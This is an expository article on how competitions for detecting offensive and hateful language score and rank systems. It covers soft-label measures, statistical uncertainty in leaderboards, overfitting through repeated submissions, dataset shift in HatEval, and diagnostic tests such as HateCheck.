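A lower cross-entropy is better. In MD-Agreement, three of five annotators called this tweet offensive: "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist." So *p* is 0.6. If a system gives the tweet a 0.99 probability of being offensive, its cross-entropy is −[0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01] = 0.006 + 1.842 = 1.848. The table compares other answers and adds the Manhattan distance, a simpler measure that sums the errors in the two shares.

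| Probability of "offensive" | Hard answer | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Correct | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Undecided | 0.693 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 0.718 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | Correct | 1.848 | 0.78 |

The system that answers 0.99 matches the gold label and the one that answers 0.45 does not, but the second system gets a better cross-entropy score because 0.45 is much closer to the annotators' actual vote.

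A perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.673 on this tweet, but would have a cross-entropy of 0 on a tweet whose annotators all agreed. Cross-entropy therefore can't be compared between datasets with different amounts of disagreement. Partly for this reason, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, replaced it with the Manhattan distance and, for rating scales, the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance penalises a prediction more the further it is from the actual ratings.

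All of these measures treat the observed vote as the truth, but a handful of votes is a poor estimate of public opinion. If 60% of people would call a tweet offensive, exactly three out of five annotators will do so only 35% of the time. Röttger and colleagues think a representative distribution would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post.

### Did the new measures change the rankings?

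In 2023 they changed the order of the leading teams but not which teams led. The same seven filled the top places by cross-entropy and by F1 on the hard labels:

| Team | Rank by cross-entropy | Rank by F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Duxy | 1 | 2 (tied) |
| chencheng498 | 2 | 1 |
| king001 | 3 | 7 |
| PALI | 4 | 2 (tied) |
| Colain | 5 | 6 |
| stce | 6 | 4 (tied) |
| ymf924 | 7 | 4 (tied) |

Ranks changed more within single datasets. On the Arabic tweets, two teams tied for first by F1 but tied for 14th by cross-entropy. Each team could submit up to five sets of predictions, and the organisers used its best result for each measure, so a team's two ranks may come from different systems. None of these seven teams published a paper, so it is hard to say why the ranks differed.

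EXIST, a yearly competition on sexism in English and Spanish, adopted the same approach in 2023 and ranks entries separately on hard and soft labels. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, report 873 submissions from 114 teams. Six people labelled each tweet. The hard evaluation requires at least four votes for a label, so it leaves out the most divisive tweets, those that split three to three.

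The official soft measure is ICM-Soft, which gives more weight to unusual levels of agreement. For a category *c* and a vote share *v*, it starts from the information content:

information content = −log₂ (share of posts in which at least v of the annotators chose c)

The information content of a given share of "sexist" votes depends on the proportion of tweets with at least that share, which the organisers estimate by fitting a normal curve to the votes. If the proportion is a quarter, the information content is 2 bits, and if it is an eighth, 3 bits. A system's score rises with the information that its prediction shares with the annotators' votes and falls with the information that the two don't share.

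Plaza and colleagues also publish the cross-entropy of each soft entry. Ranking the entries by those values as well gives:

| Entry, sexist tweets | Hard rank, of 158 | ICM-Soft rank, of 65 | Cross-entropy rank, of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario_1 | 1 | No soft entry | No soft entry |
| UMUTeam_2 | 11 | 41 | 6 |
| GrootWatch_1 | 16 | 1 | 13 |
| fhstp_3 | 18 | 6 | 10 |

UMUTeam_2 did well on hard labels and cross-entropy but poorly on ICM-Soft, so the choice of soft measure can matter as much as the decision to use soft labels. The lowest (best) cross-entropy is 0.495, but the actual vote shares score 0.547, and no prediction whose probabilities add up to one can score lower than that. The entry that scored 0.495 was therefore probably not a valid set of probabilities.

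In 2026, EXIST used only memes and videos, and added recordings of viewers' eye movements, heart rate and brain activity to the annotators' votes. Forty per cent of the 1,306 submissions predicted vote shares, about the same proportion as for memes and videos the year before. Predicting vote shares remains hard. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes a system trained on vote shares to classify the intention behind memes. On a normalised version of ICM-Soft, the system scored 0.323, compared with 0.284 for a baseline that used only the overall distribution of labels.

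A vote share still doesn't show who voted which way. An even split between three Muslim immigrants and three other people produces the same 0.5 as a random split among six people. LeWiDi's 2025 edition therefore added a task in which systems predicted each annotator's answer, using that person's earlier judgments and, in some cases, details such as age or nationality. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference, with no toxic posts. The top four teams were the same, in the same order, for predicting shares and for predicting individual answers. Similar rankings were to be expected, since the top three teams calculated their shares from their predictions for individuals.

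On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, only the winning team predicted individual annotators' answers significantly better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, but a site that wanted to predict its users' reactions to a comment would have no labels from most of them.

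## Does a higher place on the leaderboard show a better system?

A small lead is very weak evidence that one system is better, even if every gold label is right. HITSZ-HLT won the toxic spans competition with 70.83%, and S-NLP came second with 70.77%. On 2,000 test posts, a system could gain those 0.06 points by getting about 1.2 more posts perfectly right instead of completely wrong. Another 2,000 posts from the same source could easily have put S-NLP first.

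### How much of a score is luck?

Organisers want to know how well a system would do on all posts of a certain kind, but they can test it only on a sample. The standard error measures how far a score typically moves from one random sample to another. For accuracy, with *p* for the share of correct answers and *n* for the number of posts, the formula is:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

OffensEval's 2019 test set had 860 tweets. If a system has an accuracy of 84%, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 860) = 0.0125, or 1.25 points. About 95% of samples give a result within two standard errors of the true value, so the system's true accuracy could plausibly be between 81.5% and 86.5%. Macro-F1, the official measure, is less stable because it gives the 240 offensive tweets as much weight as the 620 others. A system that finds 70% of the offensive tweets has a standard error of 3 points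 on its recall. Chance alone could therefore account for the one-point spread between second and sixth place.

When two systems are tested on the same tweets, an easy sample helps both. One system's lead over the other comes only from the tweets that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The standard error of the lead, counted in tweets, is roughly the square root of the number of such tweets. Suppose one system leads by eight tweets, or 0.9 points. If it alone is right on 44 tweets and the other alone is right on 36, the standard error is √80, or 8.9 tweets, which is more than the lead. If the systems are nearly identical and the counts are 14 and 6, the standard error is only 4.5 tweets, so the same lead is better evidence that the first system is more accurate.

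If HITSZ-HLT and S-NLP had opposite results on just ten posts, with one scoring perfectly and the other zero on each, the standard error of the lead would be 3.2 posts, more than twice the lead itself.

### Redrawing the test set

F1 has no equally simple formula, so statisticians use a method called the paired bootstrap, which treats the test set as a stand-in for all posts and draws new samples from it. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, sets out the steps:

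1. Draw posts at random from the test set until the new sample is as large as the original. Each post goes back after every draw, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score both systems on this sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Use the spread of the differences to set a confidence interval. In the simplest version, the middle 95% of them form the interval.

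If the interval includes zero, the test has not shown that either system is better.

Nava-Muñoz, Graff Guerrero and Escalante (2023), in *Comparison of classifiers in challenge scheme*, applied the method to MeOffendEs, a 2021 competition on offensive Mexican Spanish with 2,182 test tweets. The top entry, which arrived after the competition had closed, had an F1 of 0.715 on the offensive class. The table compares it with the next four:

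| Place | F1 | Lead of the top entry | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.703 | 0.013 | −0.013 to 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.685 | 0.031 | −0.001 to 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.679 | 0.036 | 0.009 to 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.671 | 0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 |

The top entry is clearly better than the fourth and fifth, but not clearly better than the second. The comparison with the third is borderline. A one-sided test of whether the top entry is better than the third gives a p-value of 0.029, below the usual limit of 0.05, but a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives about 0.058.

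A paired comparison can find a significant difference between two entries even when their separate intervals overlap. Nava-Muñoz and colleagues find one between the top and fourth entries, whose intervals are 0.686 to 0.744 and 0.648 to 0.710. This result contradicts their statement that an overlap is enough to conclude that there is no significant difference.

In a later paper, Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante (2024), in *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions*, counted how many entries they could not distinguish from the winner in several competitions. Four of these dealt with abuse in Spanish, or in Spanish and English:

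| Competition | Test posts | Entries | Tied with the winner | Tied after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETOXIS 2021, toxicity | 891 | 31 | 0 | 3 |
| MeOffendEs 2021, offensive tweets | 2,182 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| MEX-A3T 2019, aggression | 3,156 | 25 | 3 | 7 |
| EXIST 2021, sexism | 4,368 | 31 | 4 | 9 |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Without it, comparing a winner with 30 equally good rivals would produce 1.5 false differences on average. But the correction is strict and can hide real differences.

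DETOXIS had the smallest test set but the clearest winner, which scored 22 points higher than the middle-ranked entry. In EXIST, that gap was only 3 points, so the leading entries were too close to separate even with 4,368 posts.

The winner's score is also likely to be too high, since luck helps an entry reach first place. If ten equally good systems each had a standard error of 1.25 points and their luck were independent, the best score would average about 1.9 points above their true accuracy. Real systems share many mistakes, which reduces this effect.

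A bootstrap test needs every system's prediction for every post. Organisers already have these predictions, but outsiders usually see only the final scores. Bestgen suggests that CodaLab and similar platforms could report confidence intervals by default, and that researchers should publish their predictions. He prefers intervals to simply reporting whether a difference is significant, because a very large test set can make even a trivial difference significant.

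The bootstrap keeps each system's answers fixed, so it does not measure the luck involved in training. Fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices, can produce systems with different scores, and a leaderboard normally shows only one of them. Bestgen found related evidence when he compared versions of a system that rates emotions in tweets, using 20 rounds of cross-validation with a different random seed each time. Three of the six differences were significant in every round, but the other three were significant in only three, five and seven rounds. A researcher who ran one round could have reached either conclusion about those three. Some of this variation came from dividing the data differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

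### Scores from different years

OffensEval's best scores from 2019 and 2020 can't be compared directly, because the organisers changed the test tweets. In their 2023 survey, Zampieri and colleagues provide further evidence of this by running the same language models on both test sets:

| System | 2019 tweets | 2020 tweets | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry of the year | 0.829 | 0.920 | 0.091 |
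| Flan-T5 | 0.793 | 0.910 | 0.117 |
| Llama 2 | 0.715 | 0.874 | 0.159 |

Flan-T5 did not change between the two tests, yet its score rose more than the winners' scores did. A likely reason is that the organisers' models had confidently classified a large share of the 2020 tweets as harmless, and such tweets are easy for other models too. The balance of classes cannot explain the rise, because 28% of the tweets were offensive in both years.

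This is strong evidence that the second test set was easier, at least for these models, but it does not rule out progress. The 2020 winner may well have been better than the 2019 winner, and running both on the same tweets would test this. Subtracting Flan-T5's gain from the winners' gain would not measure the improvement, because a point is harder to gain at 0.91 than at 0.79. Flan-T5 also came out after both test sets were public, so its training data could have included some of the tweets.

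Even within one competition, comparing scores from different test sets can be misleading. In the StanceEval 2026 competition, systems had to decide whether Arabic tweets were for or against something. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 0.899 on women driving, a subject close to one in the training data. The best score was higher, at 0.940, on the track that was supposed to be harder, which covered electric cars and school terms, subjects unlike any in the training data. The organisers suggest that opinions on school terms were more one-sided and that the tweets on women driving contained more sarcasm, but they could not confirm either explanation.

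### How repeated submissions can fit a test set

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to fit a test set using only the scores that a team gets back, with no knowledge of the task. For yes-or-no labels, it works like this:

1. Submit many sets of completely random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each post, submit the answer that most of the remaining sets give.

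Each of the remaining sets agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 100 random submissions on 2,000 posts, the final answers would score about 55%. On new posts they would score 50%, because the method has learned nothing about language.

The false gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test posts. Quadrupling the submissions therefore doubles it, while quadrupling the test posts halves it.

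Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives a team a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score, so the team learns nothing from small fluctuations. The Ladder's largest possible error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test set. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the largest possible error by ten on an ordinary leaderboard, but by only about 1.3 on the Ladder. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can overfit severely when the test set is small.

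This problem could have arisen in the toxic spans competition. Its 91 teams made 1,385 valid submissions, an average of 15 each. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that the best score of the day tended to rise and peaked on the last day, even though the daily submission limit fell from ten to five and then to one. Some of the increase probably came from better systems, since teams had three weeks to improve them and several people teamed up as S-NLP during that time.

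But picking the best of many versions also raises the score by luck. Suppose a team submits 50 equally good versions whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest score would on average be about 0.7 points above their true level, more than ten times the gap between first and second place. The published figures can't show how much of the rise came from luck rather than real improvement.

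### The evidence from Kaggle

In practice, repeated submissions seem to do less damage than the theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared entries' scores on the public and private parts of the test sets in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If teams had overfitted to the public part, their private scores should have been clearly lower.

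In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was usually within two points and went in either direction about equally often. Even among the best entries, any overfitting typically added less than one point. Five competitions had larger gaps, but these had very small test sets, data from only seven people, or public and private parts that contained different kinds of data.

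One possible reason, according to Blum and Hardt, is that a team that uses the leaderboard only to check whether its latest version is well ahead of its previous best already behaves much as the Ladder would make it behave. Blum and Hardt's own data from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 scored submissions, also showed little overfitting. Only two of the competition's top ten public entries differed significantly from the first after correction.

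Some teams do fit their systems to the public leaderboard. In a physics competition described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the public leader fell to eighth place on the private data. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other competitions with large gaps between public and private results, but it chose them for those gaps, so they are little evidence of how common the problem is.

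The Kaggle results may not apply to competitions on toxic language. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, but OffensEval 2019 had only 860 test tweets and the toxic spans task had 2,000 posts. They also leave open whether CodaLab competitions show the same pattern. Kaggle bases its final ranking on private data, while teams in the toxic spans task kept submitting answers for the same 2,000 posts that determined their final ranking. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a more extreme case, the ARC Prize reasoning competition, whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

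### A closed leaderboard and an audit

The 2026 polarization task had stricter rules. Naseem and colleagues closed the leaderboard during the test phase and counted only the last of a team's five submissions, so a team could not keep its luckiest one. Practice submissions used separate development data, with only 100 to 349 posts per language. A team could easily have overfitted its system to so few posts, but that would have harmed its own result without giving it an unfair advantage.

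StanceEval's organisers instead checked the entries afterwards. They excluded unregistered participants, systems that used hand-made labels for the test tweets, and repeated submissions designed to reveal the correct answers. In the track on women driving, 21 of the 28 teams received a rank, and in the other track 13 of 19 did. Albalawi and colleagues do not say how many teams they removed for each reason, so these figures don't show how common cheating was.

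The audit left some uses of test information in place. The winner on women driving, JLShen, used its leaderboard scores to estimate which kinds of mistakes it was making. It found that it too often assigned an opinion to neutral tweets, and adjusted its answers accordingly. Another team, Thakaa, chose its labels so that the number in each class matched the published totals. Thakaa's method could not be used on a real site, because a moderator would not know in advance how many comments will be toxic.

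JLShen narrowly beat the runner-up, ZHR, by 0.8994 to 0.8960 on 352 tweets. Their accuracies correspond to 302 and 301 correct answers. ZHR did better when the score included neutral tweets, and it won the other track, with JLShen second.

### Systems that nobody described

The 36 teams that described their systems in the toxic spans competition tended to rank higher than the rest of the 91 that took part. Eighteen of the top 25 teams wrote a paper, compared with 18 of the remaining 66. The official results table lists only these 36 teams, whose median score was 67.58%. The median team among all 91, in 46th place, scored 65.73%, less than a point above the best word list. Readers who judge the competition by the published table will therefore overestimate how well a typical team did.

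Missing descriptions also make it hard to say why one system beat another. Two neighbouring entries might use the same model with different settings. A low rank can have nothing to do with the method. The team macech came 90th with 7.33% because it submitted its answers in the wrong order, a mistake known only because the team wrote a paper. In the right order, the same answers would have scored about 54%.

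The polarization task ranked only teams with a paper, so readers can look up every ranked method, but the results leave out 23 of the 79 teams in the main sub-task. Publishing every score and marking the undescribed systems would make the results complete and still show readers which methods they can look up.

### What rankings do show

Large gaps are informative, and so are results that repeat across test sets. In the polarization task, each of the 22 languages had its own test posts. If places in the main sub-task were assigned at random among the 56 ranked teams, a team that entered every language would reach the top three about once. UTokyo Tsuruoka Lab and NYCU-NLP each did so 12 times, which luck with particular posts could hardly explain. Both fine-tuned large language models, and NYCU-NLP combined several. However, the two best systems that covered all the languages came tenth or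 lower in five of them, so a high overall rank did not guarantee good results in any given language.

Rankings can also provide evidence about families of methods, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many teams used each one. Seven of the top ten teams in OffensEval 2019 used BERT. This is good evidence that BERT helped, because so few teams used it that only about one would have reached the top ten if it had made no difference. A year later, all of the top ten teams used BERT or related models, but this is weaker evidence because nearly every team was using them by then. The same family of models later led the toxic spans competition, where the best teams also combined several models.

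Older or simpler methods sometimes rank at or near the top. Zampieri and colleagues report that support vector machines, an older method, were among the best systems in HatEval in 2019, and that logistic regression, a simple classifier, won both tasks in the 2022 edition of TRAC. A model family that usually wins is a sensible starting point for a new dataset, but it still needs to be tested against simple methods on that dataset.

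Comparisons across teams have another weakness, because skilled teams may adopt new models sooner and might have done well with older ones too. Experiments within one team largely avoid this problem. In StanceEval, where systems built on large language models took the top places, the team saliyah tested more than forty configurations and found that large language models given a few examples consistently did better than smaller models it had fine-tuned.

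## Do competition scores predict performance on other data?

A confidence interval shows how far a score might move on more posts from the same source. The score can fall much further on posts from elsewhere, or on posts selected or labelled differently. For example, in HatEval, the 2019 SemEval task on hate speech against immigrants and women, many teams did well on the English training data and badly on the English test data.

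### How HatEval found its tweets

*SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) describes HatEval's 19,600 tweets, 13,000 in English and 6,600 in Spanish. The organisers collected tweets by monitoring the accounts of likely victims, downloading the past tweets of people they had identified as haters, and searching for keywords. The keywords included neutral words ("migrant", "refugee"), insults ("bitch", "hoe") and political hashtags such as #BuildThatWall. Most of the tweets date from July to September 2018, but most of the training tweets about women came from two earlier competitions on misogyny.

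In sub-task A, systems decided whether a tweet was hateful. In sub-task B, they also had to decide whether the tweet attacked an individual or a group and whether it was aggressive. An answer counted only if all three parts were right.

Seventy-four teams took part. These are the macro-F1 scores for sub-task A:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 69 | 39 |
| Best entry | 0.651 | 0.730 |
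| Median entry | 0.450 | 0.701 |
| Organisers' linear classifier | 0.451 | 0.701 |
| Always "not hateful" | 0.367 | 0.370 |

The English winner, Fermi, fed sentence vectors from a Google language tool into a support vector machine. Its score was about 0.08 higher than the runner-up's 0.571. Only 49% of the English entries beat the organisers' linear classifier, which used word counts and default settings. Simple methods also did well in Spanish, where two teams with support vector machines shared first place. *UA at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Perelló, Tomás and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear system that came sixth, ahead of more complex neural networks.

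On the English sub-task B, no entry beat a program that labelled every tweet "not hateful". That program got 58% of the test tweets right, because that share was not hateful, and the best entry got 57% completely right.

The teams had little warning that their scores would fall on the test data. Almatarneh, Gamallo and Ribadas Pena (2019), in *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, report an F1 of about 81% on the training data. On the test data, their F1 for the hateful class was 64% in Spanish and 36% in English. Flagging every English tweet as hateful would have scored 59%.

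A system's score on its own training data can be misleadingly high, so a score on held-out tweets is better evidence. A team from the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, set aside a random tenth of the training tweets to check its combined system (Gertner, Henderson and colleagues, 2019, *MITRE at SemEval-2019 Task 5*). In English, the system scored 86.5% on those tweets and 49.6% on the competition's test set. In Spanish, its score fell from 87.3% to 72.9%.

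### Why did the English scores fall so far?

Gertner and colleagues compared the English training and test tweets and found large differences:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets containing "bitch" | 12% | 48% |
| Share of these labelled hateful | 78% | 43% |
| Tweets with #BuildThatWall or #BuildTheWall | 6% | 23% |
| Share of these labelled hateful | 98% | 35% |

The change in the labels hurt performance, and the terms' higher frequency made the effect larger. The higher frequency alone would have done little harm. If 98% of the #BuildThatWall tweets in the test had been hateful, a system that flagged all of them would have been right nearly every time, however many there were.

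By a rough calculation, a system that flagged every test tweet containing "bitch" or one of the wall hashtags would have made up to 1,270 false alarms. The MITRE team's F1 was 63.9% on the hateful class and 49.6% averaged over both classes, which implies that its system found nearly all the hateful tweets but also flagged about 1,360 of the 1,740 harmless ones. Those few terms could account for most of its false alarms.

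Other teams had the same problem. Basile and colleagues found 569 English test tweets that all three top systems got wrong, and 507 of them were false alarms. One false alarm was an affectionate tweet about a mother who had jokingly called herself a bitch.

It is less clear why the labels changed. Gertner and colleagues suspect that the organisers annotated the two parts differently. The earlier misogyny competitions had their own guidelines, which could explain the figures for "bitch" but not those for the wall hashtags, because the organisers collected the tweets about immigrants separately. The selection of tweets is another possible cause. The organisers deliberately raised the share of hateful tweets, and if they drew hateful and harmless tweets from different searches, a hashtag could have become a sign of hate in one part of the data but not the other. Having the same people relabel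 a sample from both parts would help separate these explanations, but neither paper reports such a check.

Weak methods don't explain the drop well, since the MITRE team used much the same methods in both languages but lost 37 points in one and 14 in the other. Based on its practice scores, the team submitted a combination of systems, which scored 86.5% on the tweets set aside, rather than one of its BERT systems, which scored 84.1%. That BERT system scored 58.5% on the English test and would have come second if submitted alone.

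### Learning the topic, or the author

Unlike HatEval, most tests on whole posts use training and test data split at random from one dataset. Both parts share quirks, so a system can score well by learning them. Two papers from 2019 showed this with a popular collection of about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy labelled as racist, sexist or neither.

Many of the sexist tweets in the collection complain about women as football commentators. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse in the collection. They trained a classifier on it and ran the classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labelled 70% of them abusive, but the researchers judged that at most 5% were.

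Removing 25 topic words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, lowered the classifier's F1 on the original collection from 80.5% to 74.7%. This drop probably understates the problem, because the researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete found in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the collection, so a system could do well by recognising how those two people write. They re-ran two published systems with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%, and found a mistake in each. One had learned its word representations from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. The other had duplicated tweets from the rare classes before dividing the data, so copies of the same tweet could land in both the training and test sets.

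With the mistakes corrected, both systems scored below 80%. They scored below 50% on other collections of tweets, and below 44% on tweets from the same collection by users whose tweets were not in the training data. The last result is the most informative because the topic, platform and labelling rules had not changed.

HatEval may have a similar weakness, because its organisers downloaded the past tweets of known haters. Arango and colleagues asked the organisers which tweets came from the same users. They declined, citing privacy and arguing that detection should focus on language rather than users. Both reasons are defensible, but outsiders cannot check how many people wrote HatEval's hateful tweets.

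### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Testing a system on a different dataset removes much of the advantage it gets from such quirks. Wiegand and colleagues did this with six datasets, after reducing all their labels to abusive or not. The table gives the F1 on each dataset, first for a classifier trained on that dataset and then for classifiers trained on each of the others:

| Tested on | Abusive posts with a known abusive word | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another |
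|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments (Kaggle) | 77% | 88% | 55–85% |
| Tweets, nearly random sample | 76% | 87% | 56–86% |
| Mixed sources, nearly random sample | 65% | 83% | 49–76% |
| Mixed sources, chosen by topic | 51% | 72% | 56–66% |
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 44% | 81% | 59–65% |
| Facebook comments (TRAC) | 33% | 70% | 53–62% |

Swapping the Kaggle comments and the nearly random tweets as training data lowered scores by only two or three points, even though the two datasets came from different platforms. Most of the abuse in both is open, and open insults are much the same everywhere. Waseem and Hovy's tweets were much easier to classify than the TRAC comments when models were trained and tested on the same dataset, but most of the difference disappeared when the training data came from other datasets.

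A larger test used newer models. Dmonte, Arya and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalized Offensive Language Identification*, collected eight English datasets, converted their labels to OffensEval's "offensive" and "not offensive", and trained BERT on each in turn. This table gives macro-F1, with the third column averaging their published scores on the seven datasets that BERT had not been trained on:

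| BERT trained on | Its own test set | Average of the other seven | HatEval's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2019 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Kaggle 2018 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| TRAC 2020 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets from 2017 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| HASOC 2020 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| HatEval 2019 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Hate in Reddit conversations | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

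A model's score on its own dataset was a poor guide to its scores on others. BERT scored 0.78 when trained and tested on HateXplain and 0.77 when trained and tested on the Reddit data, but on the other datasets the HateXplain model averaged 0.60 and the Reddit model 0.40. The model trained on OffensEval transferred best, probably because OffensEval's broad definition of offensive language covers much of what the other datasets label. It scored higher on Kaggle's Wikipedia comments (0.85) than on OffensEval's own tweets.

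BERT scored higher on HatEval's test set when trained on HateXplain than when trained on HatEval's own training tweets, which supports the view that HatEval's training and test data don't match.

Dmonte and colleagues attribute the Reddit model's failure to the platform, since its dataset was the only one drawn solely from Reddit. The labels are at least as likely a cause. The Reddit annotators marked only hate, so a model trained on their labels learns to classify ordinary insults as "not offensive". On the 2017 tweets, 82% of which are hateful or offensive, the model scored 0.20, barely above the 0.15 it would have scored by always answering "not offensive".

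Adding data did not solve the problem. When the researchers trained BERT on seven datasets at a time and tested it on the eighth, it averaged 0.58 on the test sets other than OffensEval's. BERT trained on OffensEval alone averaged 0.66 on the same sets. The combined models were also trained on all of OffensEval's training tweets, so the other datasets, with their different definitions, seem to have lowered the scores.

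Work from 2026 also suggests that good scores on one kind of data may not carry over to another. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained DeBERTa on machine-written posts meant to teach it general patterns, but its F1 was still 19 points lower on HateXplain (70.9%) than on another benchmark (89.8%). In Bengali, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that models with good benchmark scores did much worse on implicit hate with sarcasm or emojis. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) concludes that a system that recognises hate speech in general may not recognise misogyny as well.

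Researchers can more easily show that scores fall on other data than explain why, because the platform, topic, definition of abuse and share of abusive posts usually all change at once. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* that even the harmless comments in a Wikipedia dataset leaned towards topics specific to that site. In July 2026, *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* noted that the field still had no method for measuring how much each cause contributes to a fall in performance.

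### HateCheck: one weakness at a time

Another approach is to write test posts that each target a particular skill. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people at organisations that monitor online hate or support its victims, and asked what moderation systems got wrong. They used the answers and earlier research to build 29 tests with 3,728 short sentences. Eighteen tests contain different kinds of hate, and eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". Five people checked every sentence, and the researchers kept it only if at least four accepted its intended label.

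They ran the tests on two BERT models, fine-tuned on tweets from 2017 and 2018, and on two commercial systems, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows how often each was right on some of the tests:

| Test | Correct answer | BERT, 2017 tweets | BERT, 2018 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred ("I hate immigrants") | Hateful | 89% | 91% | 99% | 8% |
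| Hate with spaced letters ("k i l l") | Hateful | 44% | 38% | 74% | 23% |
| Swearing without hate | Harmless | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Slurs that a group uses for itself | Harmless | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| All 3,728 sentences | | 63% | 60% | 77% | 33% |

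The BERT models and Perspective could distinguish harmless swearing from hate, so they did not rely only on rude words. But they usually mislabelled sentences as hateful when those sentences quoted or rejected a hateful phrase. On a real site, such mistakes would penalise people who speak up against hate. SiftNinja avoided most of these mistakes only because it flagged so few sentences, missing 91% of the hateful ones.

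Both BERT models had a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on their own test tweets, but that score did not reveal their failures on HateCheck. There, they did worse than a program that always answers "hateful", which would be right on 69% of the sentences.

The researchers inserted the names of seven groups into the same templates, so they could also compare accuracy across groups. The model trained on the 2017 tweets was right on 35% of the sentences about women and on 69% to 74% of those about each of the other groups. The model trained on the 2018 tweets did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. Both started from the same BERT model, so the difference most likely came from the training tweets. Perspective was right on about 80% of the sentences for every group.

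Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness, and that it may still fail on longer, messier posts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten more languages. It left out the tests on slurs that groups use for themselves, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

### Putting bias into the leaderboard

HateCheck finds weaknesses after a system is built. In 2019, Jigsaw tried to make competitors work on one of these weaknesses, unintended bias, by including it in the score for its second Kaggle competition, which used comments from Civil Comments. A system that has seen the word "gay" mostly in insults, for example, may give a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man".

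Ordinary AUC hardly registers this mistake, because few comments mention any one group. The competition therefore added three further AUCs, which Borkan and colleagues had proposed, and calculated them for each of nine identities:

- Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the identity, and shows how well the system separates the toxic ones from the harmless ones.
- BPSN AUC compares harmless comments that mention the identity with toxic comments that do not. It falls when the system gives "I am a gay man" a higher score than an ordinary insult.
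- BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention the identity with harmless comments that do not. It falls when the system overlooks attacks on the group.

For each of the three, the scorer combined the nine identities with a power mean, which gives extra weight to low values:

power mean = [(AUC₁⁻⁵ + AUC₂⁻⁵ + … + AUC₉⁻⁵) / 9]^(−1/5)

If a system has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.75 for the ninth, the plain average is 0.928, but the power mean is 0.908. The final score was the average of the overall AUC and the three power means, so this weakness would lower it by about 0.01 compared with 0.95 for every identity. In a contest as close as the one in 2018, that difference could move a system many places, so competitors had a good reason to improve their results for the worst group.

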